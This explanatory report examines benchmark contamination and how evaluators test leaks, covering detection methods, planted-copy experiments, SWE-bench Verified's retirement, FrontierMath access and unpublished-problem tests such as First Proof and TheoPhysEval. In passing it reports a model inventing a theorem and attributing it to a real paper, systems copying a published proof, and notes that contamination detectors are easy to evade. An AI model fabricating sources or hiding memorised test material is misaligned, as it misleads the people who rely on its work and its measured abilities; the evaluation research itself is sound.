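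GPQA Diamond is a better choice than most in this respect, since it was the second most popular benchmark in the study and the most popular among Western developers. But people can still quote it selectively. Astra has the highest GPQA score on Artificial Analysis' page, yet Claude Fable 5.1 came first and Astra second in the September update of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Someone promoting either model can cite whichever ranking puts it first.

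### What a result has to state

Liquid AI's page shows how much detail a tester can give. It fixes the exact version of the questions, the order of the options and the prompt, and says that each model gets five tries at every question. It also names the pattern that extracts the letter, and explains that the software removes the model's reasoning before searching for the answer. For others to reproduce a score like Astra's, the tester should state:

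- the exact model version, the date of the test, the company hosting the model and the reasoning effort
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and any that the tester left out
- the full prompt, including any system message and worked examples, and how the tester ordered the options
- the temperature, and the limits on tokens and time
- any tools the model could use, and whether it had access to the web
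- how the software extracted the answers, or which model graded them, with what instructions and how often it agreed with people
- what happened to empty answers, cut-off answers and failed requests
- the number of runs, and whether the score is an average, the best run or the result of a vote
- the standard error, and how the tester calculated it
- the result for each question, behind a barrier that keeps the questions out of training data (Epoch makes visitors to its GPQA logs pass a test that blocks bots)

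## Looking for the test questions in the training data

The margin of error on Astra's 96.3% doesn't account for the possibility that the model had already seen the questions. Researchers call a model's exposure to a test's questions or answers "contamination". It can happen during the test, if the model can search the web, or earlier, in training. GPQA came out in 2023, so any model trained since then could have seen its questions, even though the test's makers ask people not to post them.

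### What leaks, and how it gets in

Take the invented question about the electron's spin, whose answer is 3/4. A model's training data might contain any of these:

- the question itself, word for word
- a paraphrase, such as a problem about a neutron whose spin points along the y-axis and turns through 60 degrees about the x-axis
- the answer with its explanation, perhaps on a page where a student works out the square of the cosine of 30 degrees
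- a discussion of the test, such as a forum post about how many people answer 1/4

Exact copies of test questions can enter the training data from the web, where developers collect text automatically and anyone can re-upload a public test. Developers also add them by mistake. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, and have since fixed the error.

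Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a related mistake. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual patterns, but it had also used the public test puzzles. It reported scores from a semi-private set that it hadn't used for training, so the model couldn't simply have recalled those answers.

Training data can include the sources used to write a question, even if it doesn't include the question itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts an asterisk beside the model's score on PIQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, for this reason. PIQA came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and its answers were secret, but the data included some of the web pages that the question writers had used. GPQA's writers presumably drew on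 textbooks and papers as well. It's hard to object to a model learning from those, since the experts did too.

People who check a test can also leak its questions. Critics of the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam printed the questions they disputed, and David Rein has discussed one of GPQA's physics questions in public. This probably exposes only a handful of questions.

### Searching the training data

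Someone who has the training data can search it for long runs of text that also appear in the test. GPT-3's developers searched for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's developers searched for shared runs of 50 characters. The GPT-3 team then compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the questions that had no match. A lower score on those questions would suggest that contamination had inflated the overall score. The team concluded that either its search had flagged too many questions or contamination had little effect on the scores.

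Other developers have found larger possible gains from test questions in the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that Meta, in its Llama 3 report, estimated a possible gain of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a passage.

Test makers can add a canary string, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to pages that contain their questions. *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. Developers can search for the string and throw out every page that contains it. This fails when someone copies a question and leaves out the string. Users have gotten some models, including Llama 3.1 405B, to recite the BIG-bench string, which shows that the filter missed at least one page. That page may have discussed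 the string without containing any questions.

Neither kind of search works well on paraphrases, so Spiesberger and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They ran it on all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the earlier data, then used a language model to check whether the closest matches posed the same problem as the test question. They found at least one such match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

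The team then tried the filters that developers have described in their own reports. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces paraphrases, and all the filters together caught about 11%. Together they caught only 0.6% of the MBPP paraphrases.

The search for duplicates in training data would probably find fewer from GPQA than from MBPP. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have been doing for decades. The search found no duplicates from MuSR, a test of reasoning about invented stories.

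### Testing a model's probabilities

An auditor who doesn't have the training data can look for traces of the test questions in the model. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and text that was in its training data tends to get higher probabilities.

One test uses the order of the questions, which is arbitrary in most benchmark files. A model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other order. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to the questions in the published order, then shuffles them and measures again. If the model was not trained on the file, there is a 1% chance that the published order will be more probable than all of 99 random shuffles. The test only detects models trained on a good part of the file in order, so it misses questions that were scattered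 over different websites.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a different clue. Seeing an example from an unfamiliar test usually helps a model predict the next question, because it picks up the style. If the model already knows the test, the example adds nothing and can disturb what it has memorised. Their method, called CoDeC, works like this:

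1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of one test question.
2. Put another question from the same test in front of it, and measure again.
3. Record whether the model's confidence fell.
4. Repeat for every question, and work out the share for which confidence fell.

If the model's confidence fell on 170 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the score would be 86%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. In their own trials, a dataset from the model's training data scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time.

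Both methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to its input text. Anyone can get these from a downloadable model, but outsiders generally can't get them from a closed one such as Astra.

### Testing with answers alone

To test a closed model, an auditor can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject can be enough to work out the right answer, but it gives no obvious way to work out which wrong answers the question's writer chose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models could fill in the hidden option.

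The test requires care with science questions because good wrong options are often predictable. In the electron question, the wrong option 1/4 comes from an obvious mistake, so a capable model could guess it without having seen the question. Reproducing an odd phrase word for word is better evidence that a model has seen the question.

Auditors have also given models only the name of a benchmark and asked for its questions, or given them the options without the question. If a model recites the text, that is strong evidence of contamination. A model that can't recite it may still have been trained on the questions, since a model can learn from a page without being able to repeat it.

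### How often the detectors are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that use a model's probabilities to look for test questions in its training data. They used 25 models, most with known training data, so that they could check the results. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%).

Even that figure makes the methods look better than they are. In one set of trials, the team used the three methods to check whether OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, had trained on the training and test portions of three benchmarks. It had trained on only one of the six portions. A detector that always answered "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, and none of the methods did that well.

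The methods failed for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with a set that the model is known not to have seen. It combines several measures that suggest whether a model has seen a text, then tests whether the suspect set scores higher than the unseen set by more than chance would explain. This worked well when the two sets were otherwise alike. But benchmark makers often build the training and test portions differently, and those differences led to false positives. For example, the method wrongly identified parts of MMLU and DROP as training data for OLMo 2.

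Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates an unseen set, so the auditor doesn't need to find one. A small language model is trained on part of the suspect text and generates imitation endings for the rest. The auditor then checks whether the suspect model's probabilities help to separate the real endings from the fake ones. With only 2,000 texts to train on, the small model produced poor imitations. On most of the texts, a program using only the wording could pick the real ending from a pair almost 90% of the time, so the probabilities could add little. When the small model had far more text to train on, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, far fewer than the 2,000 texts that were too few for good imitations.

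CoDeC couldn't tell apart two portions of the same dataset. In trials on the Pile, a large public collection of text, it marked all 32 cases as contaminated, although half of them weren't. Zawalski and colleagues had mostly compared very different kinds of text, such as old training data and new benchmarks, which helps explain their 99.9% result. They also found that training a model on some MMLU questions raised its CoDeC score on other MMLU questions, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove that the test was in the training data.

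Reading a model's internal activity hasn't solved the problem either. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that uses this method. Given one text the model had seen once and one it hadn't, the detector identified the seen text 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A dishonest developer could probably also hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* calls evading the detectors "alarmingly easy" for models trained to reason at length.

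### What planted copies do to a score

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of leaked test questions by training small models from scratch and adding questions from seven multiple-choice tests to the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times and others up to 144 times. The researchers left out another 10,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

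| Model size (adjustable numbers) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a test question in the training data were enough to raise the larger models' scores by 15 points. But these models were trained on relatively little text, about 20 tokens for each adjustable number in the model, an amount known as the Chinchilla rule. Developers now use far more, and Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times that amount. When Bordt and colleagues kept training their smallest model on fresh text, the benefit faded, and it was gone after five more times the Chinchilla amount, even for questions with 144 copies.

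*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same fading, although a statistically significant difference remained at 144 copies. The paper's explanation for this difference is that the groups of questions probably differed in difficulty to begin with.

The effect also faded in a larger model. Training OLMo-7B on four copies of several tests raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the model's remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

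So leaked questions can matter a great deal or hardly at all. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the difference to the model's capacity to memorise the test, which grows with its size, and to how much memorising the test reduces its errors in training. That reduction is tiny if the test makes up a tiny part of the training text.

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,000 times as many as Bordt's 774-million-parameter model, so one copy of a GPQA question would make up a much smaller share of its training data. The benefit from that copy would fall by a smaller factor, because large models memorise more from each copy. Still, a few stray copies on the web seem unlikely to teach a model much of GPQA.

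Test questions that enter the training data late are a bigger worry. Developers finish training a model on much smaller, carefully chosen datasets. The same questions make up a larger share of these datasets, and little training follows in which the model could forget them. The ZebraLogic questions turned up in the data for one of these last stages.

The kind of answer a model has to write also matters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems, into the training text of small models. The models had to write full solutions instead of choosing an option. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Raising the sampling temperature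 from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one random wrong word could make the model lose track of the memorised solution. This happened more easily with longer solutions.

This protects GPQA scores less than it might seem to, because a model has to memorise only one short answer per question and can give that answer whatever course its reasoning takes. Shuffling the options stops the model from relying on a memorised letter, but it can still recognise a memorised answer such as "3/4".

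Spiesberger and colleagues seem to contradict Schaeffer's result on reworded problems. They gave Olmo 3 extra training on paraphrases of half the MuSR test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points, as much as with exact copies. The set-ups explain much of the difference. Schaeffer's models were tiny and were trained on the problems early on, among ordinary web text. Olmo 3 was a finished model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, and its extra training used worked solutions by a stronger model. Its scores rose equally on the half of the test left out of that training, so it had learned how to do that type of question rather than remembering answers.

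### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented contamination in a leading benchmark is in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons.

Many of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some of the automatic tests required details that the instructions never gave. In one task, a solution passed only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%. The top score at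 the time was 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had seen the answers. The tasks come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't mentioned in the task, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

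OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact text of the task in some cases. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them.

This is convincing evidence that all three had trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many tasks, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the leak added to their scores. The SWE-bench fixes were public before the benchmark existed, unlike GPQA's questions, which were new when the test came out.

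### How much of GPQA Astra would have to remember

Could memorisation alone explain Astra's lead over the experts? Suppose that Astra is really only as good as they are and would get 81.3% on questions it had never seen. Suppose also that it has memorised a share m of the test and always gets those questions right. Then:

0.963 = m + (1 − m) × 0.813

m = (0.963 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.80

Astra would have to have memorised about 80% of GPQA Diamond, or 159 questions. The share is high because the model would have got most of those questions right without memorising them.

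The answer depends heavily on how good the model is without any help:

| Accuracy on unseen questions | Share memorised to reach 96.3% | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 174 |
| 81.3% | 80% | 159 |
| 90% | 63% | 125 |
| 95% | 26% | 51 |

The calculation assumes that the memorised questions are a typical mix of easy and hard. If they were all questions that Astra would otherwise miss, 30 would be enough. There is no obvious reason why a leak would contain only those, though questions that people argue about online may well be harder than average. Imperfect memory would raise the number needed. If Astra got 98% of the memorised questions right, it would need to have memorised 90% of the test.

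The bound also covers only remembered answers. Practice on similar questions can raise a model's score on questions that never leaked, as it did for Olmo 3, and counting memorised questions would not measure that gain.

Within those limits, a modest leak can't explain the 15-point gap. If 10% of the questions had leaked, a model as accurate as the experts would gain about two points, which could still easily change the order of the top ten models.

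### What "none detected" means

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines can never have general intelligence, regard contamination as a reason to distrust benchmark scores altogether. They cite a review of 55 studies that concluded that no detection method works consistently across different kinds of leak, levels of access and stages of training. Because "contamination can rarely be ruled out", they consider a high score weaker evidence of ability than it looks, though they don't claim that every high score is contaminated.

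That much is hard to dispute after Zarzecki's results. But Landgrebe and Smith go on to say that models do well on benchmarks because their training data contains much of the test data. This doesn't follow, because being unable to rule out a leak doesn't show that one happened. The size of any leak also matters. For GPQA, their explanation would require most of the test to have leaked and the models to have memorized it.

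Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to work out what an audit could have missed. A finding of no contamination can mean that the test is clean or that the audit was too weak to notice. For an audit that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real leak 80% of the time, the smallest leak it can detect is roughly:

smallest detectable share = 2.49 / (d × √n)

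Here n is the number of questions, and d is the strength of the detector, measured as the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions relative to the usual spread of scores among unseen ones.

To measure how strong the traces are, Shihab and colleagues further trained a small model on data that included four copies each of 200 questions from a reading test. Exact copies gave a d of about 1.0, paraphrases 0.7, and copies with the words shuffled 0.44. Training on only the answers left no measurable trace.

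With 198 questions and a d of 1.0, the smallest detectable share is 18%, or 35 questions. For paraphrases it is 25%, or 50 questions. These figures are optimistic because they assume an unlimited supply of comparable clean questions. The formula also underestimated the number of questions needed in all nine trials where Shihab and colleagues used it to plan an audit.

A leak of 35 questions would add about three points to the score of a model at the experts' level, and about one point if the model's true accuracy was 95%. An audit could therefore miss contamination that decided which model came top. But a d of only about 0.22 would be enough to detect a leak of 80% of the questions, so even a poor detector should notice a leak big enough to explain Astra's whole lead, unless the model had seen only the answers.

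Nobody outside OpenAI can easily run that audit, because it requires Astra's probabilities and clean questions that closely resemble GPQA's. OpenAI could search the training data directly, which Zarzecki and colleagues consider more reliable than any statistical test. A result of "none detected" would be useful to readers only if the company said which stages of training it searched, whether it looked for paraphrases and worked answers as well as exact copies, and how many planted examples its search found.

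## Testing on questions the model cannot have seen

Leaks are hard to detect from outside, so testers can instead give a model questions it can't have seen. If it still does well, memorised answers can't be the reason. Benchmark makers do this in four main ways.

| Kind of question | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions, which the makers never publish | The same test can compare models for years | Outsiders can't check the answer key, and developers receive the questions whenever someone tests their models |
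| Questions written after the model's training ended | The model had no chance to learn the answers | Each question is new only once, and replacements are expensive |
| Altered versions of published questions | A memorised answer is wrong | The model may know the method, and the change may make the question harder or easier |
| Problems nobody has solved | There is no answer to leak | Nobody knows how hard they are, and some may be impossible |

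GPQA Diamond has none of these protections, so this kind of evidence about Astra has to come from other tests.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, is private, but OpenAI paid for it and can see most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI gets all the problems and the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and didn't yet have it when the benchmark came out in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

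OpenAI's agreement not to train on the FrontierMath problems was verbal. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that breaking a written commitment would carry more legal risk.

A developer that has the questions can also benefit from them without training on them. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of solving any problem, and tests them all on the same 28 problems. The best of the ten will score about 64% by luck. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, the extra 14 points will disappear on new questions.

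Epoch later added Tier 4, the hardest level. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 and their solutions. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237.

This split is a direct check for leaks, because a model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI has in full. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

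| Model and test | Problems OpenAI has in full | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The held-out problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI had, but the standard error of the gap is nearly 8 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. With so few held-out problems, the check would detect a very large leak but could miss one that raised scores by several points.

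### How Tier 4 went from 5% to 97.6%

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology news site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro to 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra.

Part of this rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final figure was 42%. Secrecy probably let the errors last longer, since outside mathematicians couldn't check the answers as FutureHouse did for Humanity's Last Exam.

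The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that in June Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. Two of the remaining 43 are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's score of 97.6% is therefore 40 out of 41.

The repairs can't explain the whole jump. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the old 48 problems. Even if each of the 12 corrections had given it one more correct answer, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. The remaining 24 percentage points must come from other causes, such as a better model or more computing per problem.

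OpenAI's copies of the problems can't explain Astra's score either. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed came from the held-out set, 13 held-out problems were left. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 that Epoch had not given OpenAI under their agreement.

### How a private question leaks

Those held-out problems had still passed through OpenAI's computers, because Epoch can test a closed model only by sending each problem to the company that runs it. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because Epoch's usual software kept timing out.

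After a run like this, the company has the text of the questions and the model's attempts, but not the answer key. If it keeps them, it could have a stronger model or a mathematician work out the answers, then add these to the next model's training data. Published scores also reveal a little about the answers, because if two runs differ on only one question, the change in the score shows which answer was right. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done any of this with FrontierMath, but it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

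Some companies offer "zero data retention", which means they don't store what customers send. First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research problems in mathematics, relied on this. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that problem writers could discuss their problems with an AI model only under zero data retention. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary trials because it wasn't available on those terms. Testers must still trust the company not to store the problems, unless they can download the model and run it on their own computers.

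### First Proof

First Proof uses each set of problems once and then publishes everything. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research, and Nature reports that their proofs haven't appeared in print or online.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems solved at least six between them, but it was sometimes unclear how much the people running them had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose some of the company's entries as the best of a few attempts.

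For the second round, which finished in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and chose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models many times. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

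The best system was ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich, which gave passing answers to six problems. It produced nothing on a seventh because of errors in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved that problem when run alone, so the organisers thought ProofCouncil might well have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the result as "six or seven". When run alone, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave passing answers to five problems.

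With only ten problems, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points. The organisers had also tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any. They dropped two other candidate problems because the answers followed too easily from published work. The results therefore apply to problems that leading models could not solve quickly, and to systems that predate Astra. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third round for August to October 2026.

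The referees' reports are more informative than the score about what the systems had remembered. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved how short a paper strip of a given width can be and still form a Möbius band. He changed the problem so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and two kept his labels for the points. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who did this would have been flagged for plagiarism. The systems could fetch papers during the test, so they may have looked the proof up instead of remembering it.

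On a problem about random processes, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. On a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem that matched the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

### TheoPhysEval

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. In October 2026, Astra solved 49 of the 50 (98%) with access to web search and code execution, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

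The contributors often started with a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions enough to change the answer. One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in how information leaves a black hole. The published calculation is for five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem has four dimensions. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation. Altered questions expose copying from published work, as when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions and got the problem wrong.

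The 98% comes from a single run, and with 50 problems the 95% range is roughly 90% to nearly 100%. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak, because some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. They also changed the answer key during the study, after experts rechecked several problems that Astra seemed to have gotten wrong and found that their own solutions were wrong and Astra's answers were correct. As with GPQA, rechecking only the disagreements would miss any problem where the experts and the model made the same mistake, though this is less likely when the answer is a long decimal than when it is one of four options.

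Altering a test can also lower scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt to exclude past software flaws. Some of the drop may have occurred because Astra could no longer rely on recall, but the new version could also be harder.

### Answers found online during the test

A model that can search the web during a test may find the answers there, even if it hasn't memorised them. This is a serious problem for public tests such as GPQA, but much less of one when the questions are unpublished. For this reason, Epoch AI lets models search the web on FrontierMath, and it considers looking up mathematics papers fair, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

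Chandra and colleagues gave five models the 50 physics problems twice, once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |
| All five | 177 of 250 | 174 of 250 |

Web search made almost no difference overall. Astra missed three problems without search that it solved with search, and it wrongly answered that two of them were impossible. It solved no additional problems without search, but even if web access had no effect, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

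These results show how much models gain from looking up papers. Models could gain far more from looking up answers, since a single page might contain the answers to a whole test. A tester could measure this gain by running a public benchmark with and without access to pages that discuss it. Cutting off internet access is safer than blocking a list of known pages, which would miss copies.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives models no internet access but lets them consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. All of the test's problems were still unsolved in August 2026, so the library can't contain a complete solution.

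### What new questions imply about memorised scores

If models got high scores mainly by remembering answers, they should do badly on unpublished questions. Astra got nearly everything right on the held-out part of FrontierMath and on TheoPhysEval. Some of those answers may have leaked, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them did.

This also makes a large leak a less likely explanation for Astra's GPQA score. Given its results on research-level problems, Astra is very likely better than the experts on unseen physics questions. However, TheoPhysEval has no chemistry problems, and chemistry makes up nearly half of GPQA Diamond.

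Models also benefit from remembering published research. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because they can reproduce specialised formulas without looking them up. In First Proof, systems did best when a problem resembled something already published. A high score on altered problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with no close precedent.

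### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

People often recommend private questions as a way to stop a benchmark from becoming saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 60 benchmarks. For each one, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and compared it with the gap that chance could produce:

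saturation = exp(−R²), where R = gap / standard error of the gap

The saturation score is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Nearly half of the benchmarks (29) were highly saturated, with scores of at least 0.7. Private and public benchmarks had similar scores.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though. If private benchmarks were as likely as the rest to be highly saturated, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four was. Even that result would not have met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, so the study can't show that secrecy makes no difference. It also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one time, not how quickly it became saturated.

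The formula also tends to overstate saturation. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14. If the best model scored 96.3% and the fifth-best 91.3%, GPQA would get 0.74 and count as highly saturated, although the ordinary standard error would just about separate the two models. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but the ranking hardly changed.

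The more reliable findings are that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

Keeping a test's questions secret makes a high score more believable, but models can still saturate the test as they improve, even if nothing leaks. This happened to FrontierMath's Tier 4 in about 14 months.

### Problems nobody has solved

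The surest way to prevent a leak is to use questions nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer could check. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have never found one, and a program could quickly check any candidate.

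Most open problems ask for a proof instead of an object like this, so they don't fit the format. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the chosen problems have no solution of the required kind. When anyone solves a problem, Epoch removes it, because later models could look up the solution. Models therefore aren't all tested on the same problems, and Epoch doesn't produce a score for comparing them.

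FrontierMath Erdős scores models on 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose ones he considered both important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models resolved none.

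With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved three more. One was a question from 1931 about sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

Nobody could have leaked these answers, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a new proof may still combine known techniques. Requiring the proof to be written in Lean can also hide ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it, especially if the argument relies on earlier results that nobody has yet put into Lean. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects published solutions to end up in the training data of later models, but it can then leave out the solved problems and compare models on the rest.

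*OpenProblemBench* (2026) avoids Lean by having four AI models judge the solutions to 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. Astra scored 14.0%, but this depends heavily on the judges. If Astra had solved 3% of the problems, judges who wrongly accepted 11% of its failed attempts would produce the same score. Such mistakes are plausible, since First Proof's referees noted that one of the flawed proofs contained an error a non-expert would struggle to find.

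None of these percentages can be compared with a human score the way Astra's 96.3% on GPQA can be compared with the experts' 81%. Mathematicians score zero on Bloom's list because he included only problems they hadn't solved, though they have solved hundreds of Erdős's other questions. For a fair comparison, people and models would have to start on the same new problems at the same time, with similar budgets. If the problems were as hard as Bloom's, nearly every attempt by people or models would probably fail, so it would take a very long list to show who was better.

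## How more computing at the time of the test raises a score

Astra resolved three more of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures with larger budgets and repeated attempts than it had within the normal limits. The extra results came from more computing during the test. A tester can raise a score this way by four main methods: letting the model reason for longer, taking a vote over many answers, having a checker choose among many answers, or giving the model tools and helpers.

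### Longer reasoning

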